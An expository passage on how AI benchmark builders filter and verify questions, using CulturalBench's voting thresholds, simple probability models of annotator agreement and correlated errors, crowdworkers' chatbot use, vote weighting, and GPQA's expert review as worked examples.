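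Neither version reports how many questions would have passed at another threshold, or what share passed in each region. Readers therefore cannot tell whether accepting three votes out of five would have kept a few dozen more questions or most of the missing ones, or whether Bangladesh lost a larger share than the United States. The builders could calculate both figures from the individual vote tallies without collecting new data.

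The totals also don't show why the questions failed. Many may have been poorly drafted rather than about a custom people disagree on. *No Shortcuts to Culture* (2026) gives some idea of how common drafting faults can be. Its builders used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to generate questions about Indonesian culture that require several steps of reasoning. They manually reviewed a random sample of 3,000 and judged 57% acceptable. Another 26% had serious faults because they contained a false statement, gave away the answer or made no sense. The rest had lesser problems, such as awkward translation or clues that fitted more than one province.

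Acceptability varied widely by question type, and only 25% of the questions that asked for a comparison were acceptable. CulturalBench's questions were simpler, and each began with a person's own observation, so its drafts probably had fewer serious faults. Both sets have a figure near 56%, but this is a coincidence, because the Indonesian reviewers graded quality and the CulturalBench voters answered the questions. Still, a builder who loses half the candidates in a vote should check the drafts for faults before concluding that the subject is too subjective.

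### Other ways to require agreement

More recent builders also require agreement to keep a question, but what people must agree on varies.

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) had native Igbo speakers review every item for cultural accuracy, language and context, and revised or removed any item on which they did not agree. Revision can save a good question that has a bad answer option, whereas CulturalBench's vote would discard it. It also makes the retention rate less informative, because a surviving question may differ from the one reviewers first disputed. Ideally, the reviewers would then judge the revised wording.

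The Igbo builders also told writers to avoid regional variation that would produce several valid answers. This should reduce disputes at the final review, but it also makes writers less likely to ask about customs that vary between towns. Retention rates do not include questions that were never written, so a set that loses 10% of its questions in a vote does not necessarily cover a culture better than one that loses half.

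*SATA-BENCH* (2025) covers subjects outside culture, including law and biomedicine, with questions that have several correct answers. Its builders checked clarity and correctness separately. First, five annotators rated whether each question and its options were clearly written, and the builders kept the question if the share who agreed was above 0.8. Read literally, this requires all five to agree, because four out of five is exactly 0.8. If the builders meant "at least 0.8", the threshold was the same as CulturalBench's.

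After this and other filtering, 1,650 questions remained. At least two of three experienced annotators then reviewed each one. They saw the original answer and four answers from language models, without the models' names. If the two disagreed, the third looked at everything and either settled the answer or discarded the question, a procedure called adjudication. The builders removed 47 questions for ambiguity or disagreement and 46 for other quality problems, leaving 94% of the questions reviewed.

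The 94% is far above CulturalBench's 56%, but several differences in procedure raise it. Unclear questions had already been removed. The annotators were shown proposed answers, and it is easier to accept a plausible answer than to produce the same one independently. When two people disagreed, a third gave an opinion, whereas automatic removal would have lowered the figure. The subjects probably matter too, since a reviewer can often find support for a legal or biomedical answer in a text. With so many differences, the gap between 56% and 94% is weak evidence of how much of CulturalBench's loss comes from culture being subjective.

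### From votes to test questions

CulturalBench turns the surviving questions into two tests, Easy and Hard. The Easy test is multiple-choice. The 1,554 questions with one agreed answer keep their original options, and the 142 with several agreed answers have combined options, such as "tissue and book".

In the Hard form, each of the four original options becomes a separate true-or-false question. The model might have to judge whether Singaporeans usually reserve seats with tissues, then whether they use books. It gets credit only if all four judgements are right. This prevents a model that always replies "false" from earning credit for getting three of the four judgements right on a question with one correct answer.

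The Hard form also removes two advantages of multiple choice. A model that guesses at random is right 25% of the time on the Easy form, but only 6.25% of the time on the Hard form, where it must get four separate judgements right. A model that sees all the options together can also choose the most plausible one even if it is unsure about each. When it must judge each option separately, a model that gets 90% of judgements right, with independent errors, would get credit for only 66% of the questions.

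Questions with several correct answers suit the Hard form because their original options can stay unchanged. The builders found that models often struggled with these questions and tended to settle on one answer. For example, a model asked which utensils Chinese people usually use may accept only chopsticks.

The Hard form, however, depends more heavily on the details of the vote. In the earlier tally, tissue received four votes and book received three. The Easy form's key is still reasonable because tissue was the most popular option. In the Hard form, a model must call book false to get any credit, although three of the five local voters chose it. The Hard form also treats the voters' answers to one question with four options as four separate verdicts, but a lack of votes does not necessarily mean that voters judged an option false. A voter who recognised "tissue" at once may not have considered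 whether some people also use umbrellas.

*CultureForest* (2026), a later set of 5,378 items from 53 countries and regions, extends the same approach by asking each item as a multiple-choice question, a series of independent yes-or-no judgements and an open-ended question. It labels the yes-or-no form "Medium" and the open-ended form "Hard", so Hard scores on the two sets measure different things.

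### How models score

In CulturalBench's first model tests in 2024, GPT-4o scored highest on the Hard form with 61.5%, about 27 points below its score on the Easy form. People scored about 92%.

Researchers still test new models on the set. In *x1* (2026), a study of how models can choose which language to reason in, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 84.6% when it answered directly and 89.2% when it reasoned first. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, scored 78.8% and 81.3%. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) compares seven models of about 8 billion parameters, which scored between 46.7% and 69.4% without extended reasoning. The strongest models available in late 2026 were not among those tested and may well score higher.

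The form of the test matters more here than most differences between models. Wizwand's *Cultural Reasoning on CulturalBench-Hard (CB-H) (test)*, an online leaderboard, lists Qwen3-32B at 44.6% on the Hard form in April 2026. Its highest entry, the same model adapted with a method called C-Mining, reached 47.0%. The unadapted model's *x1* score is more than 30 points above its Hard score, which strongly suggests that the *x1* scores come from the Easy form. If so, DeepSeek-V3.2's 89.2% is close to GPT-4o's 2024 score on that form, and comparing it with GPT-4o's 61.5% on the Hard form would wrongly suggest rapid progress.

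The version of the set can also differ. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, an October 2025 review of 20 cultural benchmarks, still lists CulturalBench with the first version's 1,227 questions. Two teams that report a CulturalBench score may therefore have used sets that differ by 469 questions, as well as different forms of the test.

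## How does the voting threshold trade errors against questions kept?

A simple probability model can roughly compare CulturalBench's four-of-five rule with requiring three or five votes. It also shows which faults a stricter threshold does and doesn't remove.

### A worked pool of 1,000 questions

Suppose each annotator votes for one option and has a chance *p* of choosing the leading answer, the one most people in the population would give. If the five votes are independent, the chance that at least four go to the leading answer is

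5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The first term covers the five ways one annotator can dissent, and the second covers a unanimous vote. With a threshold of three, the formula gains a third term, 10p³(1 − p)², because two annotators can dissent in ten ways.

Now take an invented pool of 1,000 questions. On 700 clear questions, each annotator picks the leading answer with probability 0.9. On 300 contested questions, the probability is 0.6. Counting only votes for the leading answer, the thresholds give these averages:

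| Votes required | Clear questions kept (of 700) | Contested questions kept (of 300) | Total kept | Contested share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 694 | 205 | 899 | 23% |
| 4 of 5 | 643 | 101 | 744 | 14% |
| 5 of 5 | 413 | 23 | 437 | 5% |

Requiring three, four or five votes out of five loses about 6, 57 or 287 clear questions, respectively. Raising the threshold from three votes to four removes about two contested questions for every clear one, but raising it from four to five removes about three clear questions for every contested one. Unanimity loses so many clear questions because one slip rejects a question, and five people who are each 90% reliable all avoid a slip only 59% of the time.

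These results depend heavily on the assumption that annotators choose the leading answer to a clear question 90% of the time. If the rate is only 80%, perhaps because the instructions are confusing, the four-vote rule loses 184 clear questions instead of 57. At 95%, it loses 16. Clearer wording and better recruitment can therefore save more good questions than a small change in the threshold.

The same dependence makes a retention rate hard to interpret. CulturalBench kept about 56% of its candidates in the second version. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, that rate implies that about 38% of the pool was clear. Changing the 0.9 to 0.8 raises the implied share to about 56%. CulturalBench's voters could also select several options, so neither estimate should be taken as a description of the set.

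The table leaves out errors in which a minority answer wins the vote by chance. This can happen on a contested question if everyone who rejects the leading answer prefers the same alternative. If 40% of the population favours that alternative, it gets at least four of the five votes about 9% of the time. The four-vote rule would then keep another 26 contested questions, with an answer key that most of the population would reject.

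If the dissenters on every question agree on one alternative, about 10% of the surviving keys are minority answers under the three-vote rule, 3.4% under the four-vote rule, and 0.7% under the five-vote rule. If the dissenters instead spread evenly over three wrong options, the number of minority answers kept under the four-vote rule falls from 26 to about one. A stricter threshold is therefore most useful when a question has one popular alternative answer.

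### What guessing does

If five annotators each guess at random among four options, some option gets at least three votes about 41% of the time, exactly four about 6% of the time, and all five about 0.4% of the time. Requiring three matching votes is therefore a weak test if annotators often guess, while requiring four filters out most questions on which everyone is guessing.

Letting annotators select several options changes the odds that a question passes by chance. If each annotator ticks each option with probability one half, a given option gets at least four votes about 19% of the time. With four options, at least one passes 56% of the time. Even if the vote must be unanimous, a question passes 12% of the time.

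Ticking half the options at random is extreme. If each person ticks each option with probability one quarter, the chance that some option gets four votes falls back to 6%. A builder who allows several selections should therefore check how many options each annotator ticks on average. Someone who regularly ticks two or more where others tick one adds votes but little information.

When a few guessers are spread thinly through the pool, the main harm is the loss of good questions, because three other voters rarely pick the same wrong option as a lone guesser. If one vote in ten is a random click, the chance that a vote on a clear question goes to the leading answer falls from 0.9 to 0.835, and the four-vote rule loses about 135 clear questions instead of 57.

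Some careless annotators follow a fixed habit instead of guessing at random. If all five always click the first option, every question passes unanimously. Shuffling the options separately for each annotator turns those clicks into random guesses, which the threshold can mostly filter out.

### When voters share an error

The binomial formula assumes that, on any given question, one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Condorcet's jury theorem, the classic argument for majority voting, makes the same assumption. It holds that if independent voters are each right more often than not, adding voters makes the majority vote more reliable. But annotators may make the same mistake because they read the same website or learned the same false story about their country at school.

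Suppose that on a fifth of the clear questions, all five annotators repeat one person's vote. Each vote is still right 90% of the time, and any errors go to the same wrong option. The four-vote rule would then give about 14 of the 700 clear questions a wrong key, compared with fewer than one if all votes were independent. Requiring unanimity would still leave about 14, because all five votes match even when the repeated vote is wrong.

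The builder would see no warning sign in the tallies. Unanimous votes on clear questions would rise from 413 to about 471, so the annotators would look more reliable.

One way to measure the loss of information is the effective number of voters:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of voters and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors, with 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. The shared votes above have a correlation of 0.2, so five voters provide about as much information as 2.8 independent ones. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that adding voters never reduces the uncertainty in the average vote to zero while the correlation stays above zero. At a correlation of 0.2, even a thousand voters provide less information than five independent ones.

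Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this formula to AI models that judged which of two answers was better. Five smaller models, each run with two prompt styles, served as ten judges. Their errors had an average correlation of about 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4. The effective number summarises how much information the votes contain, but Hossain and colleagues caution that it does not predict how accurate the majority will be.

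Diversity among the judges helped more than their number. Adding five smaller models to six leading ones roughly doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% on their own, so the gain in independence did not fully make up for the weaker judges. By analogy, a builder might recruit annotators from different towns and age groups, as long as they all know the custom in question.

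A vote adds almost nothing when the voters make nearly all the same errors. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) examines stock-market calls by three AI models. It gives the standard result that if each voter is right with probability *p*, a majority of three independent voters is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, which would be 64.9% for these models. But their errors had a correlation of 0.96, and the majority was right only 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single model.

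Models also tend to choose the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

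This shows that if annotators ask chatbots for answers, five people who consult five different chatbots could still give the same wrong answer. It doesn't measure how often people share mistakes, and human errors may well be more varied.

### How often do annotators use chatbots?

The best direct evidence suggests that crowd workers seldom use ChatGPT for their submissions on at least one major platform. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers on Prolific, which recruits research participants, to 712,930 submissions. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, it contributed to only 1% of submissions. That share did not detectably rise between December 2022 and February 2026.

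The 1% could be too low because about three-quarters of the workers also used another AI service more than once a month, and the study had no access to those conversations. It could also be too high because the study included only people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, who are probably more likely than others to use it for paid work. All of them lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada.

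The rate of AI use among crd workers may depend heavily on the platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people in mid-2025 and looked for signs of AI use in their written answers, such as pasted text. They suspected AI use by fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific but more than 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks. They could not confirm individual cases, and people may be less inclined to use a chatbot for multiple-choice questions than for questions that require typing.

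If chatbots cast 1% of all votes, spread at random, they would do little harm to a five-person vote, because two or more of the five votes would come from chatbots on only about one question in a thousand. At 10%, this would happen on about one question in twelve. At 80%, chatbots would supply at least four of the five votes on 74% of questions, enough to decide the answer key if they agreed.

But Sehgal and colleagues found that 5% of workers, 21 people, made 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. In a small national pool, such as CulturalBench's annotators from Bangladesh, one or two heavy users could vote on many of the same questions. Suppose two of five votes come from a chatbot that picks the most tempting wrong option, and each of the other three annotators independently has a 10% chance of choosing it. The wrong option then passes the four-vote rule 2.8% of the time, compared with 0.05%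 if all five annotators vote independently with that same 10% chance.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested the effect of giving annotators a shared source of suggestions. Crowdworkers labeled 200 quotes from community conversations about COVID-19, with five people per quote. Some saw labels suggested by GPT-4, and others saw no suggestions. The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that the crowd also chose at each threshold.

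| Votes required | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The strict threshold kept out more of the suggested labels in absolute terms. But suggesting labels roughly doubled the share that passed with three votes and multiplied the share that passed unanimously by at least 3.5. A unanimous vote therefore became much weaker evidence that people had reached the same judgement independently.

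The shared suggestions also made GPT-4 look better. Schroeder and colleagues scored it with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both wrong and missed labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the majority labels from unassisted annotators and 0.79 against those from annotators who had seen its suggestions. An evaluation set whose answer keys were influenced by a chatbot would likewise reward models for repeating the chatbot's mistakes.

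The experiment showed these annotators suggestions on every quote, so the results don't measure how much ordinary chatbot use would shift a vote. The task was also subjective, and people who know a custom well might be more willing to reject a wrong suggestion.

Multiple-choice votes give a builder few clues about AI use. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers about written responses. Of the 100 with relevant experience, 44 had noticed AI-generated responses. The most common signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion. Multiple-choice votes have no writing style, so a builder can check only timing and patterns across questions.

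Platforms do not yet fill this gap. Prolific's detector screens only open-ended responses, but just over half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Researchers also approved and paid for all 60 assisted submissions where the instructions clearly prohibited AI and a payment decision was on record. Researchers could plant questions that locals find easy but common chatbots get wrong, much as QAMPARI planted wrong answers to catch careless workers.

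### More voters or more questions?

Every extra vote on one question uses money that could pay for a vote on another. The table below shows three ways to allocate about 5,000 votes, with the same probabilities and the same mix of 70% clear and 30% contested questions as before.

| Rule | Candidate questions | Clear kept | Contested kept | Total kept | Contested share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
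| 3 of 3 | 1,667 | 851 | 108 | 959 | 11% |
| 4 of 5 | 1,000 | 643 | 101 | 744 | 14% |
| 8 of 10 | 500 | 325 | 25 | 351 | 7% |

For the same number of votes, requiring three people to agree unanimously keeps more questions than requiring four of five, and a smaller share of contested ones. Random guesses pass either rule about 6% of the time. But the unanimous rule needs 667 more candidates and discards 27% of the clear questions, compared with 8% for four of five. It makes sense when drafts are easy to produce, such as when a language model writes them. If each question starts with a local person's own observation, losing a quarter of the good ones may outweigh the votes saved.

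Ten voters give the cleanest but smallest set. They separate the two kinds of question better because chance matters less in a larger vote. The benefit would be smaller if the extra voters made the same errors as the first five.

Most research on dividing an annotation budget addresses the slightly different problem of comparing two models reliably when every item stays in the set. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) used five collections of human labels to simulate two models, one that drew its answers from the same distribution as the people and one that had some random noise mixed in. They varied the number of items and the number of raters per item to see which combination detected the better model with the fewest annotations.

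The best number of raters per item depended on how the models were scored. When they were scored on matches with the most popular human answer, as in an ordinary benchmark, one or two raters worked best in four of the five collections. The fifth, which had twelve possible answers, did best with 100. When a model's answers were compared with the full spread of human answers, the best number ranged from 40 to 240. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude from this work that the usual three to five raters are often too few. For simple accuracy, though, the study's results favour more items rather than more raters.

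Later work makes even that advice less certain. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real ratings instead of drawing them from a fitted distribution, and accounted for the fact that one person usually rates many items. Compared with the earlier simulation, the best number of raters for measuring accuracy on a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety rose from one per item to 40, and the number of annotations needed rose from 1,000 to 5,000.

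Tracking individual raters probably doesn't explain the change from one rater to 40, since 40 also did better in a version of the new simulation that did not track them. On a set of social media comments, one rater per item was still best for accuracy. The result seems to depend on the data and the details of the simulation, so a small pilot is worth running before fixing the number of voters.

Other studies are similarly divided. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that as many as 100 responses per item can give more reproducible comparisons on a fixed budget. By contrast, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found that spreading labels across items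 did better than concentrating them on fewer at all 15 budget levels tested, and significantly better at 14. It also found that, in three collections, the first additional label on an item improved predictions at least two and a half times as much as the second.

None of these studies tested a filter that discards questions. The finding that one rater is sometimes enough doesn't apply to such a filter, because its builder needs enough votes to check each answer key before deciding how many questions to write. The evidence still suggests that going from five voters to ten on every question is often a poor use of money if the aim is a single accuracy score. Extra votes are probably more useful on questions close to the threshold.

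### Weighting votes by reliability

A plain vote gives careful and careless annotators equal weight. In 1979, Dawid and Skene introduced a method that estimates each annotator's reliability and the correct answers together. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority vote, and measures how often each annotator matches them. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to the more reliable annotators, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

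Qing, Endriss and colleagues, in *Empirical Analysis of Aggregation Methods for Collective Annotation*, use a simplified version in which each annotator has one accuracy *a* for all questions, and errors fall evenly across the wrong options. With *K* options, the best weight for that annotator's vote is

log[(K − 1)a / (1 − a)]

On a four-option question, an annotator who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 3.3, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 1.5. Someone who guesses at random is right 25% of the time and gets a weight of zero.

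These weights can reverse the result of a threshold. Suppose three annotators with 90% accuracy choose "tissue" and two with 60% accuracy choose "book". The four-vote rule drops the question, but if the model's assumptions hold and no option was more likely beforehand, "tissue" has about a 99.9% chance of being right. If four annotators with 60% accuracy choose "tissue" and one with 90% accuracy chooses "book", the question passes, although under the same assumptions "tissue" has only about a 93% chance of being right.

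Nobody knows the annotators' true accuracies in practice, so Qing and colleagues estimated them from each person's agreement with the most popular answers. Annotators judged whether one sentence followed from the other in 800 pairs, each with ten crowd labels. Plain voting matched the reference answers 85.6% of the time, and weighted voting matched them 93.3% of the time. Repeating the estimation, as in Dawid and Skene's method, gave a slightly lower 93.0%.

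The comparison overstates the benefit of weighting because plain voting produced 65 ties, which counted as errors. If a coin toss settled them, plain voting would reach about 90%. On 150 sentences where annotators chose the meaning of "among", weighting raised accuracy only from 81.3% to 82.7%, and settling six ties by coin toss would eliminate that gain. On 300 questions sorted by type, accuracy rose from 85.7% to 86.7%. Weighting seems to help most when some annotators are much less reliable than others and each has answered enough questions to show it.

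Weighting annotators by their agreement with the majority does little to correct shared mistakes. If most annotators believe the same false story, those who repeat it get a high weight and the person who knows better gets a low one. Someone who accurately reports a less common custom can also get a low weight. For cultural questions, it is safer to estimate reliability from questions with independently confirmed answers than from agreement with the majority.

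#### The CrowdTruth comparison

Another approach is to keep some of the answers that fall short of a majority. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018) tested a method called CrowdTruth in *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*. It scores each possible label by how strongly the votes support it. In their example, ten people describe a sound. Five write "animal", three "dog barking", two "walking", one "echo" and one "loud". A label's score is its vote count divided by the square root of the sum of all the squared vote counts, here √40. "Animal" gets 0.79 and "dog barking" gets 0.47. A majority vote keeps only "animal", whereas a cut-off of 0.4 keeps both.

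Precision and recall measure the gains and losses from a majority vote. Precision is the share of accepted labels that are correct, and recall is the share of correct labels that the method accepts.

| Task | Majority vote: precision | Majority vote: recall | CrowdTruth: precision | CrowdTruth: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between medical terms | 92.4% | 78.1% | 86.0% | 96.2% |
| Events mentioned in tweets | 98.4% | 88.5% | 96.5% | 94.5% |
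| Words describing events in news | 98.5% | 37.5% | 98.4% | 92.9% |

Majority voting raised precision by about six points in the medical task but lowered recall by 18 points. In the news task, it missed well over half of the correct labels and improved precision by almost nothing. Recall was even lower in a fourth task, where people described sounds in their own words.

CrowdTruth had some advantages in this comparison. Dumitrache and colleagues chose the cut-off that best balanced precision and recall on the same data they used to report results. When annotators and experts disagreed about a label, one of the authors decided whether it was correct. The two methods performed about equally well on the medical task when judged by the experts' labels alone.

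The very large loss in the news task is also a poor guide to CulturalBench, where voters chose from four options. The medical relations and tweet tasks are closer because they had fixed lists of answers, and their losses were moderate. Those losses still matter for questions with several right answers, where the threshold for accepting a second answer may need to be lower than the threshold for keeping the question.

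### The margin of error on a smaller set

Losing questions also makes the overall score less certain. If a model answers a share *s* of *N* questions correctly, and the questions are like a random sample of those the builder could have asked, the standard error of its score is

√[s(1 − s) / N]

The first version of CulturalBench cut 2,486 candidates to 1,227 questions. For a model with 60% accuracy, the cut raises the standard error from about 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points and the 95% margin of error from about ±1.9 to ±2.7 points. Both are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving the set increases them by about 40% rather than doubling them.

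Losing questions matters more when two models have close scores. Suppose exactly one of them is right on 20% of the questions. To be statistically significant at the 5% level, a lead would have to be about 1.8 points with 2,486 questions and about 2.5 points with 1,227. This assumes the filter removes questions at random, which is unlikely if some topics or groups lose more than others.

Extra questions reduce random error but don't correct wrong keys, so a larger set is not always better. In the worked pool, moving from four votes to five raises the standard error at 60% accuracy from about 1.8 points to 2.3, but it cuts the share of minority keys from 3.4% to 0.7% in the worst case, where all dissenters agree. A builder could reasonably prefer the smaller, cleaner set for measuring how close a strong model is to a perfect score. The larger set may be more useful for ranking models that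 are far from perfect, since many of the bad keys will affect all the models similarly.

The builder can also restore the lost precision by writing more questions. Keeping 744 questions under unanimity would require about 1,700 candidates in the example pool instead of 1,000, and about 3,500 more votes.

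## What does expert verification add, and where does it fail?

A vote can produce a good answer key only if most of the voters know the answer. Five members of the public could not identify the product of an unfamiliar chemical reaction, however strict the agreement threshold, because all five would be guessing. Builders of harder sets therefore rely on expert verifiers, chosen for their relevant knowledge. Experts are scarce and expensive, so most questions get only two or three judgements, and each mistake has a larger effect on the result.

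### Who counts as an expert?

For research-level science, builders mostly look for credentials in their question writers. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a set with an Olympiad part and a Research part. Forty-two former olympiad medallists and national team coaches wrote the short-answer Olympiad problems. Another 45 scientists, from doctoral candidates to professors, wrote the Research tasks, which are like those they meet in their own work.

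In medicine and programming, experience of the work matters as much as a degree. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public version of OpenAI's test of health conversations, says that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to build it. OpenAI worked with 93 developers experienced in Python to check the programming tasks in SWE-bench, an older set. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), these developers did not need to know the software projects in advance, but they had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had already labelled. Unlike a CV, a test like this can show whether a good programmer can also spot an unfair question.

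For everyday customs, expertise comes from lived experience, as it does for CulturalBench's voters. Verifiers also need to know the language of the questions well. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a native Thai speaker found numerous cultural biases and ambiguous wordings in ThaiExam, a set of questions in Thai. Outsiders often cannot see such faults, and training in the exam subjects would not make up for weak Thai.

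### Solving the question or reviewing the key

Some builders hide the answer key and ask an expert to solve the question. Others show the expert the key, usually with the writer's rationale, and ask whether it is right. Blind solving produces an independent answer, so a match is evidence that the key is right. Key review is faster, but the expert starts from the writer's answer and reasoning, and so is more likely to accept any assumption hidden in them.

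The CritPt problem with two possible conventions shows how this can happen. A physicist who solves it from scratch has to choose a convention and may notice that the question doesn't specify one, but a physicist who reads a tidy derivation that uses one convention may check only the algebra. Psychologists call this pull towards a starting point anchoring. Schroeder and colleagues found that crowdworkers were similarly drawn to the labels GPT-4 suggested. Experts may resist better, but they are unlikely to be immune.

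To illustrate the trade-off, suppose 10 of 100 questions have wrong answer keys. A blind solver matches the key on 80% of the sound questions and 10% of the faulty ones. A reviewer who checks the key accepts 98% of the sound questions but also half of the faulty ones.

| Method | Sound questions kept (of 90) | Wrong keys kept (of 10) | Wrong share of the kept questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind solving | 72 | 1 | 1.4% |
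| Key review | 88 | 5 | 5.4% |

Blind solving gives a cleaner set but discards 18 good questions because the expert gets them wrong. It can also be impractical. Wang and colleagues designed each Research task to take at least three to five hours. Having two experts solve each of the more than 200 tasks would take at least 1,200 to 2,000 hours, so their reviewers understandably read the answers and solutions instead. HLE's reviewers also worked from the writer's rationale.

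Rationales can expose errors too. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a workshop whose contributors had to write out a solution to every question they submitted. In several cases, writing the solution revealed a mistake and led to a corrected answer. Later, all the contributors could read each other's questions and solutions alongside the models' answers, and the discussions led to further corrections, some major. Contributors also rechecked their own questions that no model had solved. Unsolved questions are a sensible place to look for wrong answer keys, but a fresh expert would be less likely to repeat the question writer's mistake.

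A builder can get much of the benefit of both methods by asking the expert to commit to an answer before seeing the key. *SATA-BENCH* partly did this. It told annotators to try to solve each question before looking at the proposed answers, but the answers were included in the material they received, so the builders had to trust them not to look ahead. A form that reveals the key only after the annotator submits an answer would enforce the order with little extra work.

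The instructions also asked for at least five minutes on each question, and the pay was at least $35 an hour. Two annotators would cost about $6 per question at the minimum time and rate. The earlier clarity check cost six cents per question, at 1.2 cents a rating.

### GPQA: experts against non-experts

GPQA, released in 2023, is a set of difficult four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is a useful case because its builders recorded experts' answers before they saw the key and their opinions afterward.

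A specialist wrote each question with an explanation of the answer. An expert in the same field then tried to solve it and gave feedback, and the writer could revise the question once. Another expert in the field answered the resulting version. Finally, three skilled people from other fields tried it with unrestricted access to the web. Their attempts tested whether the question was hard to look up, since a question an outsider can answer by searching requires little specialist knowledge.

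According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the experts matched the key 65% of the time. The non-experts managed only 34%, even though they spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. The builders then formed three nested sets:

| Set | Questions | Condition for experts | Condition for non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended | 546 | None | None |
| Main | 448 | At least one of two matched the key | At most two of three matched it |
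| Diamond | 198 | Both matched it, or one did and the other made a clear mistake | At most one of three matched it |

Diamond, the set on which developers usually report scores, contains 36% of the questions collected. Some of the excluded questions were faulty, but others were merely too easy for outsiders or too hard for one of the experts.

#### Why the experts disagreed with the writers

An expert accuracy of 65% could mean that up to 35% of the questions were faulty, or that the questions were so hard that even specialists often got them wrong. The builders read all the experts' comments to find out. In about a quarter of the cases where an expert had disagreed with the writer, the expert explicitly described having made a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the agreement rate by about nine points, to about 74%.

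*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* describes the 74% as the experts' accuracy after setting aside flawed questions, but the adjustment discounts mistakes the experts admitted making. The difference matters because admitted mistakes count in the set's favour, while nine points' worth of flawed questions would count against it.

The true error rate could be higher or lower than the remaining 26%. Some experts may have been wrong without realising or admitting it, which would make the rate lower. But experts admitted mistakes only after seeing the writer's answer and explanation, so anchoring may have persuaded a few to give up a correct objection, which would make it higher. The 65% reflects blind solving alone, while the 74% also depends on the experts' review of the answer key.

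Collecting and checking the questions cost about $120,000, excluding the lead researcher's salary, or about $220 per question collected and $600 per question in Diamond. The experts earned nearly $100 an hour on average, and each question took roughly two hours of paid time, including the non-experts' attempts. Longer reviews would have cost more, and specialists with good jobs may not want the extra work at any affordable rate.

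### Does agreement prove that a key is correct?

Two experts can both match a wrong key by luck or by making the same mistake as the question's writer. Suppose 20 of 100 questions have wrong keys, and each expert matches the key on 80% of the sound questions and, by guessing, on 25% of the faulty ones. Both experts then match the key on about 51 sound questions and one faulty question, so only 2.4% of the agreed questions have wrong keys. If the writers' errors are common misconceptions that each expert repeats half the time, both experts match on five faulty questions, and the share with wrong keys rises to 9%. Requiring both experts to match the key removes most of the faulty questions in both cases, but shared mistakes make it less effective, as they do a crowd vote.

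Requiring the non-experts to fail doesn't help with this, because they usually fail to match a wrong key too.

Experts can also agree on the answer to a badly worded question. One GPQA physics question asked for the Kraus operators of a quantum state. Kraus operators describe a process that acts on a state, so a state doesn't have any. The first expert admitted to a careless mistake and liked the question. The second pointed out the wording error, but the only round of revision was over, so it stayed in. A careful solver could still find the keyed answer by ruling out the other options.

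The rule for Diamond is also looser than it sounds. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* says that both experts answered every question correctly, but their accuracy would then be 100%, and the online catalogue labindex lists it as 81.3%. If that figure averages the two experts' answers, about 37% of Diamond questions, or 74 of the 198, must have entered because one expert was right and the other had made a clear mistake. For those questions, the evidence for the answer key is one expert's matching blind answer and a judgement about why the other expert got it wrong.

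The available estimates still suggest that most of Diamond is sound. labindex cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 8% of the questions may be invalid. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* searched several sets for questions on which stronger models tended to reject the answer key. It flagged six of 165 GPQA questions (3.6%), compared with 4.6% of all the questions it examined. Even those six may not be faulty, because GPQA's writers deliberately included tempting wrong answers.

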